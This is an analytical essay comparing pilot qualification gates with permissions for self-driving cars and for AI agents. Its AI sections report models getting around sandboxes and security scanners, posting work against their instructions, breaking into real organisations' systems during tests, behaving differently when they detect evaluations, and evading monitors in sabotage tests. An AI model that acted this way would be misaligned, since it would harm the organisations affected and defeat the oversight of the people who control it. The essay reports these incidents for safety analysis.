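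Keeping a driverless car within its permitted limits is fairly simple when the limit is a line on a map. Weather is harder, because the car or its operator must first recognize that conditions have changed. The manufacturer therefore has to explain how the system detects bad weather and what it does next. One permitted response is to reach a "minimal risk condition," a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash.

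### California's three stages

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the present rules on April 28. A company moves through three stages:

1. It tests its cars with a safety driver behind the wheel.
2. It tests them with nobody in the driver's seat. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that most companies need 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver first.
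3. It deploys them outside a testing program, after another 50,000 miles without a driver.

The total is therefore 100,000 miles for an ordinary driverless car and ten times that for a heavy truck. Members of the public may ride during testing, but only for free.

Few companies advance beyond testing with a driver. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six that had received a permit to test without one. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing.

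Driving 50,000 miles without a serious crash is weak statistical evidence that a company's cars are safe. Cars that averaged one serious crash every 16,700 miles would still have a 5 percent chance of covering that distance without one. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a serious crash about every 17 months. Driving 50,000 miles can expose frequent problems, but it cannot show that a car is as safe as a careful human driver.

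The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV can consult outside experts about the safety case, and approves the application only if it is satisfied. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk," which leaves much to the DMV's judgment.

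A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it adds a road type, geographic area or vehicle model, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, changes the operating hours or level of automation, or lifts a restriction on a condition such as snow. The company also needs an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain." The rule does not specify how many of those miles must be in the new conditions. If a car meets a closed construction zone once every 5,000 miles, the test would include about five such zones.

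Under this system, a driverless car company has to request and justify each extension of its permissions, whereas an American captain gets normal weather minimums automatically on reaching 100 hours.

The DMV can also take back part of a permission. It can restrict the number of cars, the hours, the area, the types of road or the weather they drive in, or require a safety driver in the car again. It can do this immediately, even if nobody has been hurt, if it finds an "imminent hazard," meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish.

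### How Waymo added territory

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). In California, Waymo needs permission from the DMV to operate its cars on public roads and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to collect fares. The dates below come from the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

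| Area for driverless service | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 10, 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 17, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
| Much of the rest of the Bay Area and Southern California, and Sacramento | November 21, 2025 | August 14, 2026 |

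The DMV made all these decisions before the 2026 rules. The last approval also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai.

For each new area, the CPUC reviewed Waymo's passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as helping riders find the right car and responding to a hostile person outside it. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo for more information about how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions.

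San Diego's transit agency objected to the final expansion. It warned that stalled Waymos could block trolley tracks, and cited a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The CPUC's staff rejected the protest because road safety was the DMV's responsibility and broader policy belonged in a separate proceeding. This division of work is sensible, but it meant the staff approved the service without deciding whether the transit agency was right.

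Waymo publicly argues for expansion largely on the basis of its crash record. In November 2025, it claimed 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That comparison is the company's own, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

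### Freeways and airports

Waymo had been testing on California freeways since at least August 2024, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge. Waymo began carrying passengers on those freeways in November 2025.

Waymo paused its freeway rides six months later. ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026) reported that the pause affected San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and that rides to the airport also stopped. A car with permission to serve an airport also needs permission to use the road that leads there.

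In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones. The company's recall report includes more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo changed the software and returned to the freeways in late July.

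On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an imminent hazard. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. By then, it was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is accurate, it barely measures safety in construction zones, because it averages over all of Waymo's driving and few of those miles pass through a closed lane. Similarly, a pilot's total hours are a poor measure of how well the pilot lands in fog.

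The ban applies only to freeways, and Waymo's service on ordinary streets continues. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The regulation sets no waiting period or number of miles. The DMV must lift the restriction once Waymo's data satisfy it that the company has fixed the problem. Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, so its freeway driving returns to the first stage.

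### Snow and floods

Waymo is approaching snow more gradually. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and combining that experience with simulation and closed-course tests. Waymo reports "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions. By then it had driven over 100 million miles without a human driver, so even 90,000 snowy miles would be less than a thousandth of that distance.

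*Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) describes the steps Waymo usually follows in a new city. In Philadelphia, people drove the cars in the summer of 2025. The automated system took over in December with a driver still in the seat, and by March 2026 Waymo had not started driverless service there.

Denver had a warm, dry winter that year, so Waymo's cars drove in less snow there than the company might have wanted. Waymo argued that this mattered little because the whole fleet benefits from what one vehicle learns. Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, quotes the company citing snowstorms in Minneapolis and freezing temperatures in Florida. This sharing is an advantage over pilots, who must each build up their own hours. But shared software also spreads faults, so one missed road closure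 can lead to a recall of thousands of cars.

Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026, before it had finished testing its cars for the city's winter. It was still testing them in snow in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. The company recalled nearly 3,800 cars and tightened their weather limits. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that another Waymo stalled in floodwater in Atlanta about a month later. Waymo watches forecasts and live conditions and suspends service when flash floods are possible.

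In November, Waymos stopped in flooded streets in San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) describes one that blocked a crosswalk and forced other cars to drive around it. Stopping was probably better than driving into deep water, but a stopped car can also be a hazard. An operator therefore has to withdraw its cars before they reach the edge of their domain, which requires a good forecast. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in advance when more storms approached the following week.

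### Limits on AI agents

People can limit an AI agent in several ways at once. Suppose a company wants an agent to correct errors in its customer records. It could first give the agent a copy of the records in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the live system. It could let the agent use a search tool but not a deletion tool, and block access to the internet. Later, it could connect the agent to the live records but require an employee to approve each change.

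OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that many safety controls work on individual actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users approve each action by default, but they can choose to have actions approved automatically.

Approval prompts are useful only if people read them. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. That rate could mean that most of the requests were reasonable, or that many users approved them without looking. To find out, someone would have to insert a few harmful requests and count how many users refuse them.

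Automatic approval removes the interruptions, but it also gives the agent much more authority at once. Users can turn it on without first supervising a minimum number of tasks. They usually do so because they want the work done faster or are tired of clicking.

### Whose experience Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people use these settings. The company analyzed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40 percent.

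Anthropic grouped this data by how long people had used their accounts, not by how much similar work a particular version of the agent had completed safely. A programmer with 750 sessions could switch to a model released that morning and leave automatic approval on, whereas an airline pilot who changed aircraft would need new training and supervised flights.

A programmer who has watched an agent make hundreds of changes may still know from experience which ones deserve attention, just as a check pilot can safely let a new first officer attempt a harder landing. Unlike the check pilot, though, the programmer has not passed an assessment as a supervisor and has only kept using the product.

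As with pilots, the increase may partly be due to people who dislike handing work to an agent and stop using it before their 750th session. Anthropic notes that some users may just be changing the default to suit their preferences.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, an online collection of notes on AI research. A turn is the work an agent does between messages from the user. The higher rate suggests that experienced users moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, or interrupted more because they could no longer refuse a bad action in advance.

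The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it.

Anthropic concluded that users give its models less latitude than the models could handle. That is plausible as a claim about whether the models can finish long tasks. But an agent that can finish a long task may still take a harmful shortcut along the way, so the conclusion does not show that users should grant more latitude.

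### Levels of autonomy and certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and separately from its capability and the environment it works in. For example, a very capable agent can still ask before every step. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the role the user keeps. The descriptions below follow *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the levels to help organizations classify the risks of their own agents. The examples continue the customer records case.

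| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts on the user's commands | The user names each record to change |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works together with the user | The user and the agent divide the records between them |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, but asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which of two addresses is current |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only in specified risky situations | The agent asks before deleting a record |
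| 5 | Observer | Works with full autonomy | The user can only watch the changes in a log |

The levels describe how involved the user is and don't measure the danger of the work. An agent at level 5 in a sandbox may do less harm than one at level 2 with access to a bank's payments, so Feng and colleagues treat the environment separately.

Under a proposal for autonomy certificates, an outside body would evaluate an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A new tool or setting could therefore require a new evaluation. An agent would gain wider authority based on the result of that evaluation, and a long period of use would not be enough by itself. The certificate resembles a pilot's type rating with conditions attached, but it is still a proposal, and there is no record of whether certified agents cause fewer problems.

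A newer scheme adds delegation, in which one agent gives work to another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out levels from A0 to A4. An A0 agent may only observe. An A1 agent can analyze and recommend, and an A2 agent can act with prior approval from a person or an equivalent outside check. An A3 agent acts by itself within set limits. Only an A4 agent may also pass limited authority to subordinate agents.

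The scheme separates what an agent may do from how independently it may do it. A company could let an agent issue refunds of up to $100 but keep it at A2, so that an employee confirms each one. Putting delegation at the top also makes sense, because an agent that can let ten others issue refunds by themselves can multiply a mistake that it would otherwise make one refund at a time.

### OpenAI's pause and restart

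OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model's permissions and then restored some of them. The company had trained the model to work by itself for very long periods, and announced around May 2026 that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access and monitored what happened.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

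On another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. A person approving one step at a time could easily have missed what the steps did together.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

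Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that all the ones they missed were low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, on July 20, reported no serious circumvention since.

This replay is a better basis for wider authority than elapsed time because OpenAI tested the faults that had led to the pause. But the evidence is thin. OpenAI gave no counts and judged the severity itself. It used situations similar to those that had guided its changes, so the replay could not show how the model would behave in unfamiliar ones. The model also did not always attempt the same bad action when OpenAI reran a situation.

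The label "low severity" is also open to question. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model started a second agent session with a setting that skips the usual approvals, which gave that agent more freedom than the job required.

### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

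OpenAI restricted one kind of work for its GPT-6 Astra model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company designated Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests but can still be used for other work. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

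A higher assessment of Astra's ability led to tighter limits on the model. A pilot who demonstrates more skill usually gains permissions, but skill at breaking into computers is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Access to Astra's full cyber capabilities therefore depends largely on who requests it, and a tester's trustworthiness is not evidence that the model will stay within its instructions.

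## Does the reasoning carry over from pilots to AI agents?

The airline gates let pilots work in ordinary conditions first and difficult ones later. That is a sensible way to hand out authority if five things are true:

1. Pilots get better at a job by doing it.
2. A small share of conditions carries a large share of the danger.
3. Somebody can recognize those conditions in advance.
4. Pilots who do well under supervision go on doing well without it.
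5. A pilot who reaches the limit of their authority has something safe to do instead.

Each of these premises is roughly true of pilots, although regulators have rarely measured how true. For AI agents, each should be checked separately, because a gate can still be useful if some of them are false, but not if others are.

### Does an agent learn from its own work?

A first officer who misjudges a gust will probably handle the next one better, but a deployed AI model generally doesn't learn from its mistakes this way. Its developer sets the numbers that determine its behavior when training it, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Some agents keep notes between tasks, such as where a file is or what a customer prefers, but the model reading those notes is the same on the thousandth task as on the first.

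Supervisors can still learn a lot from those thousand tasks, such as which jobs the agent gets wrong and what its mistakes look like. A new supervisor starts without this knowledge, and a new model may make much of it obsolete.

Lessons can also reach a later model through its developer. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it did not come from either model practicing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of failures in the company's alignment tests does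 not establish reliability in other settings.

So a count of hours has a different purpose for an agent. A pilot's 100 hours of consolidation do some good even if nobody is watching closely, because the pilot gets practice. An agent's first 100 tasks are a sample of its behavior, and they provide no assurance unless somebody examines the results. A new model needs either a new sample or evidence that it behaves enough like the old one. Regulators had to revise a similar judgment about how closely the 737 MAX resembled earlier 737s.

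### How much danger a gate can remove

If 3 percent of landings take place in conditions that make an accident 20 times as likely, those landings account for 38 percent of the risk. With each ordinary landing counted as one unit of risk, the 97 ordinary landings in every 100 carry 97 units and the 3 difficult ones carry 60, which is 38 percent of the total of 157.

An airline that keeps a new captain out of those conditions gives up very few landings and avoids more than a third of the risk. If each diverted flight makes an ordinary landing somewhere else, the reduction is slightly smaller, at 36 percent, because the total falls from 157 units to 100. If the difficult landings were only twice as dangerous as the others, they would account for about 6 percent of the risk, and the restriction might not be worth the diversions.

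These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. An agent rarely does damage by reading a document, but it can by deleting records, moving money or contacting outside systems. Harm is therefore probably concentrated in a minority of tasks. A company would have to estimate how concentrated it is in its own work.

The benefit also depends on finding the dangerous cases. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks, 30 of which are each 20 times as dangerous as an ordinary task, and a filter sends risky-looking tasks to an employee for approval. If the filter catches 20 of the 30, it covers about 25 percent of the total risk, compared with 38 percent if it caught them all. If it also flags 5 percent of the ordinary tasks, the employee gets nearly 70 requests, most of them harmless, and becomes more likely to approve requests without reading them.

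### When people misread the agent's environment

Pilots can learn of bad conditions from weather reports and from what they see from the cockpit. The reports can be wrong, but a captain knows whether they are flying a real aircraft or a simulator, while an AI agent may not know whether its task is real or a test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when its models had the wrong information about that. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organization. The six runs involved three organizations, and the earliest were from April.

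The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they look for a hidden piece of information by breaking into machines on a simulated network. Anthropic told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, and neither company knew. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

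| Model | Runs | Effect | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Reached a company's database, including several hundred rows of real data | Recognized that the company was real, but continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
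| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 was in the position of a pilot whose instructor had said that a real aircraft was a simulator. Deliberately stalling would be good practice in a simulator but reckless in a real aircraft, and the pilot's skill would not make up for the false information. Mythos 5 initially reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. The systems correctly showed a date in 2026, but it then took that date as evidence that somebody had staged the scene.

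Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. That fairly describes the open connection, but it is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7. In two of its four runs, the model's reasoning was that the real company must be part of the exercise, though it had no good basis for assuming the company had agreed. The research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop, which might indicate progress. Anthropic warns against concluding much from this because the three models faced different situations.

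A gate based on the environment therefore needs somebody to check the environment itself, not just describe it in the agent's instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped. Agents have an advantage over pilots here, if people use it, because an engineer can find out today whether a machine has a connection, while a dispatcher can only estimate tomorrow's fog.

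### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Trainee pilots know when a check pilot is beside them and may behave better because of it. But they are carrying passengers in real weather, and a pilot who can't land in a crosswind can't hide that by trying harder. Supervised flights are therefore better evidence of skill than of habits, such as skipping a checklist when nobody will notice.

With AI agents, much of the concern is about habits. Developers often test them in artificial situations, which models have become good at recognizing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89,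 and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

This measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted or acts differently as a result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment suggesting that some models do act differently. The task tempted models to take an illegitimate shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a sentence in the instructions identified the task as a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same sentence, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

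Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

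The model's guess about the purpose of the test apparently mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. That makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick would ignore it in order to pass. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, but the study shows that a bad result is not automatically safe to rely on.

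#### How strong is the effect?

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which researchers added statements such as "this is a test" to a model's reasoning or removed them. One group found that this changed how often a model acted covertly, while another found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also reports only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently, although its detailed analysis of behavior covers only one model.

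Reading a model's reasoning may not show whether it recognized a test in a particular case. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that partly separated tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign in the text that the model recognized a test, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which responses would mention one. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

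#### Making tests look like real work

The best reply so far is to use real work as the test. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying information and the old model's last answer, and has the new model write that answer instead. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of these replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4 percent for real conversations, while it labeled nearly all traditional tests as tests.

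Agents' past sessions are harder to replay because agents use tools, and sending the same commands to live systems again could cause damage. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough information about the original files and commands, a model trying to tell the imitated responses from real ones did little better than chance. But a test that seems realistic to one model may look artificial to a newer one. By late 2026, according to Infobae, OpenAI was warning that newer models could notice small inconsistencies in simulated tools.

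Supervised work on real tasks avoids most of this problem and is closer to what pilots do. Some of the problem remains because a model may still reason about who is monitoring it.

### Can an agent stop halfway?

A captain who can't land can go around, hold or divert. These options are safe because people loaded extra fuel and chose an alternate airport before departure. An agent seems to have an easier fallback, since it can usually stop, and a half-written report harms nobody.

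Other tasks are most dangerous to stop in the middle. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old copy as it goes. If it stops after 6,000, neither database has all the customers, and a billing program that reads only one of them will miss thousands. The company could avoid this by having the agent copy everything first, check the copies, and then delete the originals. The agent could then stop at any point before the deletion without losing anything. But some actions, such as sending a payment or an email, have no equivalent of going around.

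A model can also stop too late. The research model in Anthropic's tests broke into a company before it stopped, and Anthropic said the model had gone further than it should have. Mythos 5's software was publicly available for roughly an hour and could run on other people's computers even if the model had stopped working.

An agent may also fail to use the fallback. In five of the six runs, the trouble began when a model could not reach its intended target and looked for another one. This suggests that being stuck may be dangerous for an agent, much as fog is for a pilot. Anthropic did not report how many runs had a model that got stuck and gave up, so nobody can calculate the risk from these cases. But the cases are a good reason to tell an agent exactly what to do when it can't finish, as the published missed approach procedure does for pilots.

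### Many copies and little time

Airlines rely on pilots having different weaknesses. Under the pairing rule, one pilot may be new to an aircraft as long as the other knows it. A company gets less protection when one copy of a model checks another's work, because both copies may misunderstand the same instruction.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of mishandling an unusual request. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 will get it wrong, and a team that can correct 25 mistakes a day will almost always keep up. If the agents are copies that all respond in the same way, there is a 99 percent chance that none gets it wrong and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 10 mistakes in both cases, but the team can't correct 1,000 mistakes in a day.

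Real agents fall somewhere in between, since their tasks differ and the same model can respond differently to the same request. Still, all four Opus 4.7 runs continued after recognizing a real company. Four captains in the same situation might also have made the same choice, but their training and experience would have differed. Aircraft can share faults too, as the MAX did, which is why regulators approve a design separately from the people who fly it. An agent is like both the aircraft and the pilot, because the same software fills both roles.

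Agents can also act faster than people can follow. A check pilot who sees a trainee drifting off course usually has a few seconds to take the controls, and the fatal accidents under supervision show that a few seconds may not be enough. If an agent changes one record a second and a supervisor takes five minutes to answer an alert, the agent will have changed 300 records by then. The research model looked at roughly 9,000 targets in a single run.

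The company can slow an agent down, though, which is not possible with an aircraft on final approach. It can set a maximum number of changes an hour, or make the agent wait for approval where a mistake would be hard to undo. Both measures reduce the speed that made the agent attractive, so companies have a reason to use automatic monitors instead. OpenAI's internal monitoring for Astra covers every task in which the model uses tools, and it pages employees who can stop the work. But when OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model could sometimes evade the monitors. Because the model was deliberately trying to evade them, this result does not show how often the monitors miss ordinary mistakes.

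### Why agents may be easier to gate than pilots

Airline regulators have always worked with poor evidence. They can't see what a pilot is thinking, repeat a landing in identical weather, or make it impossible for a captain to descend below the minimums. A company can come close to doing all three with AI agents.

#### Complete records

The Amsterdam investigators could not establish what, if anything, the captain and the safety pilot had agreed before departure, whereas Anthropic could read the commands and written reasoning in all six of its runs. It began its review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. No airline could search 141,006 past flights in that detail for a mistake that nobody had suspected at the time.

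With complete records of an agent's work, a supervisor can judge all of it, rather than a small sample like the few flights on which a pilot is observed. An outside inspector could read the same records without being present for the work or relying on the company's account of what happened.

The records are useful only if somebody looks at them. Anthropic had the April transcripts for about three months before it found the problem, and the two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. An agent's written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The record of commands is more dependable because it shows what the agent did, regardless of how the agent explained it.

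#### Tests that people can repeat

Airline accidents are too rare to test the 100-hour threshold. But a company can test an agent thousands of times in a sandbox, on tasks it isn't yet allowed to do, without harming anyone. The company can then change the instructions, the tools or the model and run the same tasks again.

AI agents can be compared on identical tasks at a scale that would be impossible for airline captains. OpenAI used its replay method to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.

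Developers can also check whether their tests predict how a model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared forecasts with the behavior OpenAI later measured in real conversations. The frequency of 13 kinds of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them, while OpenAI's older tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, did so for 7.

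The forecasts are less reliable about exact rates. One kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix. Rare failures are a harder problem, because the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A company with millions of users could therefore regularly see a serious failure that never appeared in its tests.

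Outsiders can do some of this testing too. OpenAI repeated its work with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from public data are still useful to an inspector who doesn't want to depend on the developer's own results.

#### Limits that don't depend on the agent

The 300-foot limit on new captains works only if they obey it. With an AI agent, a company can build some limits into its systems. If the company withholds the password to its payment system, the agent's judgment about payments matters much less. The company can also let the agent read a database but not change it, or set the payment system to reject transfers above a fixed amount.

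These limits can be narrower than any rule for pilots, because software can check each action in a fraction of a second. Fatigue doesn't weaken them, and they apply without a manager's intervention even when a customer is waiting, although a manager can still switch them off.

But enforcement has failed in two ways. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw in their isolated environment, while Anthropic's reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake. Better software security may prevent the first kind of failure, but preventing the second requires testing whether the limit is in place. Better models also make the first kind harder to prevent, so an environment that contained an earlier agent needs to be tested again with a newer one.

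A company can withdraw a permission from every copy of an agent at once, much faster than an airline could retrain its captains. But the company has to know what access the agents have. Mythos 5 registered its own accounts with outside services during its run, and switching off the model would not have closed them.

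## A worked scheme for an AI agent moving into riskier environments

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain a database of 200,000 customer records. The agent would correct addresses, merge duplicate accounts and remove records the company no longer needs. It would begin on a test copy, then make reversible changes to live records, and eventually help with irreversible ones, such as permanent deletion.

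The scheme below adapts the airline gates to this agent. It is an illustration with hypothetical thresholds, and no company or regulator uses it. The published proposals mentioned alongside resemble parts of the scheme.

| Pilot gate | Rule for the database agent |
|---|---|
| Type rating | The company tests one named system on a copy of the database |
| Supervised line flying | A supervisor who can stop the agent approves every change in its first 300 live tasks of each kind |
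| Consolidation | A reviewer examines 3,000 live tasks of each kind within 120 days, including the first 300 |
| Pairing limits | Until then, the agent works only with a proven reviewer |
| Higher weather minimums | Until then, the agent has tighter limits on what it may do without approval |
| Captaincy | A named employee keeps final authority, however good the agent's record |
| Three landings in 90 days | The agent requalifies after 90 days without that kind of work, or after a change in the system |

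These counts measure how much of the agent's work people have examined. The 120-day limit exists because the database and the company's rules change, which makes old evidence less relevant.

### From the test copy to live records

The company qualifies a whole system, meaning one version of a model with its instructions, tools and access rights. Adding a deletion tool makes it a different system. The test includes ordinary jobs and some that the agent cannot finish as instructed, for example because a password is missing. The agent passes the second kind only if it stops and asks. Engineers also try to reach the live database from the agent's account to confirm that the copy is separate.

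On live records, a task is one instruction and all the changes that follow from it. The supervisor must be able to cut off the agent's access and restore the old values. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a similar level of autonomy, where agents carry out tasks under supervision and their work can be interrupted and reversed.

Each kind of task has its own count, because an agent that has corrected 3,000 addresses has not shown that it can merge accounts. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) also assigns trust by skill. In its example, a sales agent assesses potential customers by itself but only drafts its part of a contract negotiation. Agents cannot edit their own trust levels, and sensitive actions need approval regardless of the agent's record. The proposal does not specify how an agent's results should raise or lower its trust level for a skill.

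*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) allows an agent to be promoted only if people rarely correct it, they correct it less often than they did three evaluation periods earlier, and someone authorizes the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically when quality falls. Requiring corrections to become less frequent suits an agent that learns from them, but taken literally, it would block an agent that needed no corrections in either period. The database scheme therefore omits this requirement and keeps the other conditions.

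### Stricter limits for a new agent

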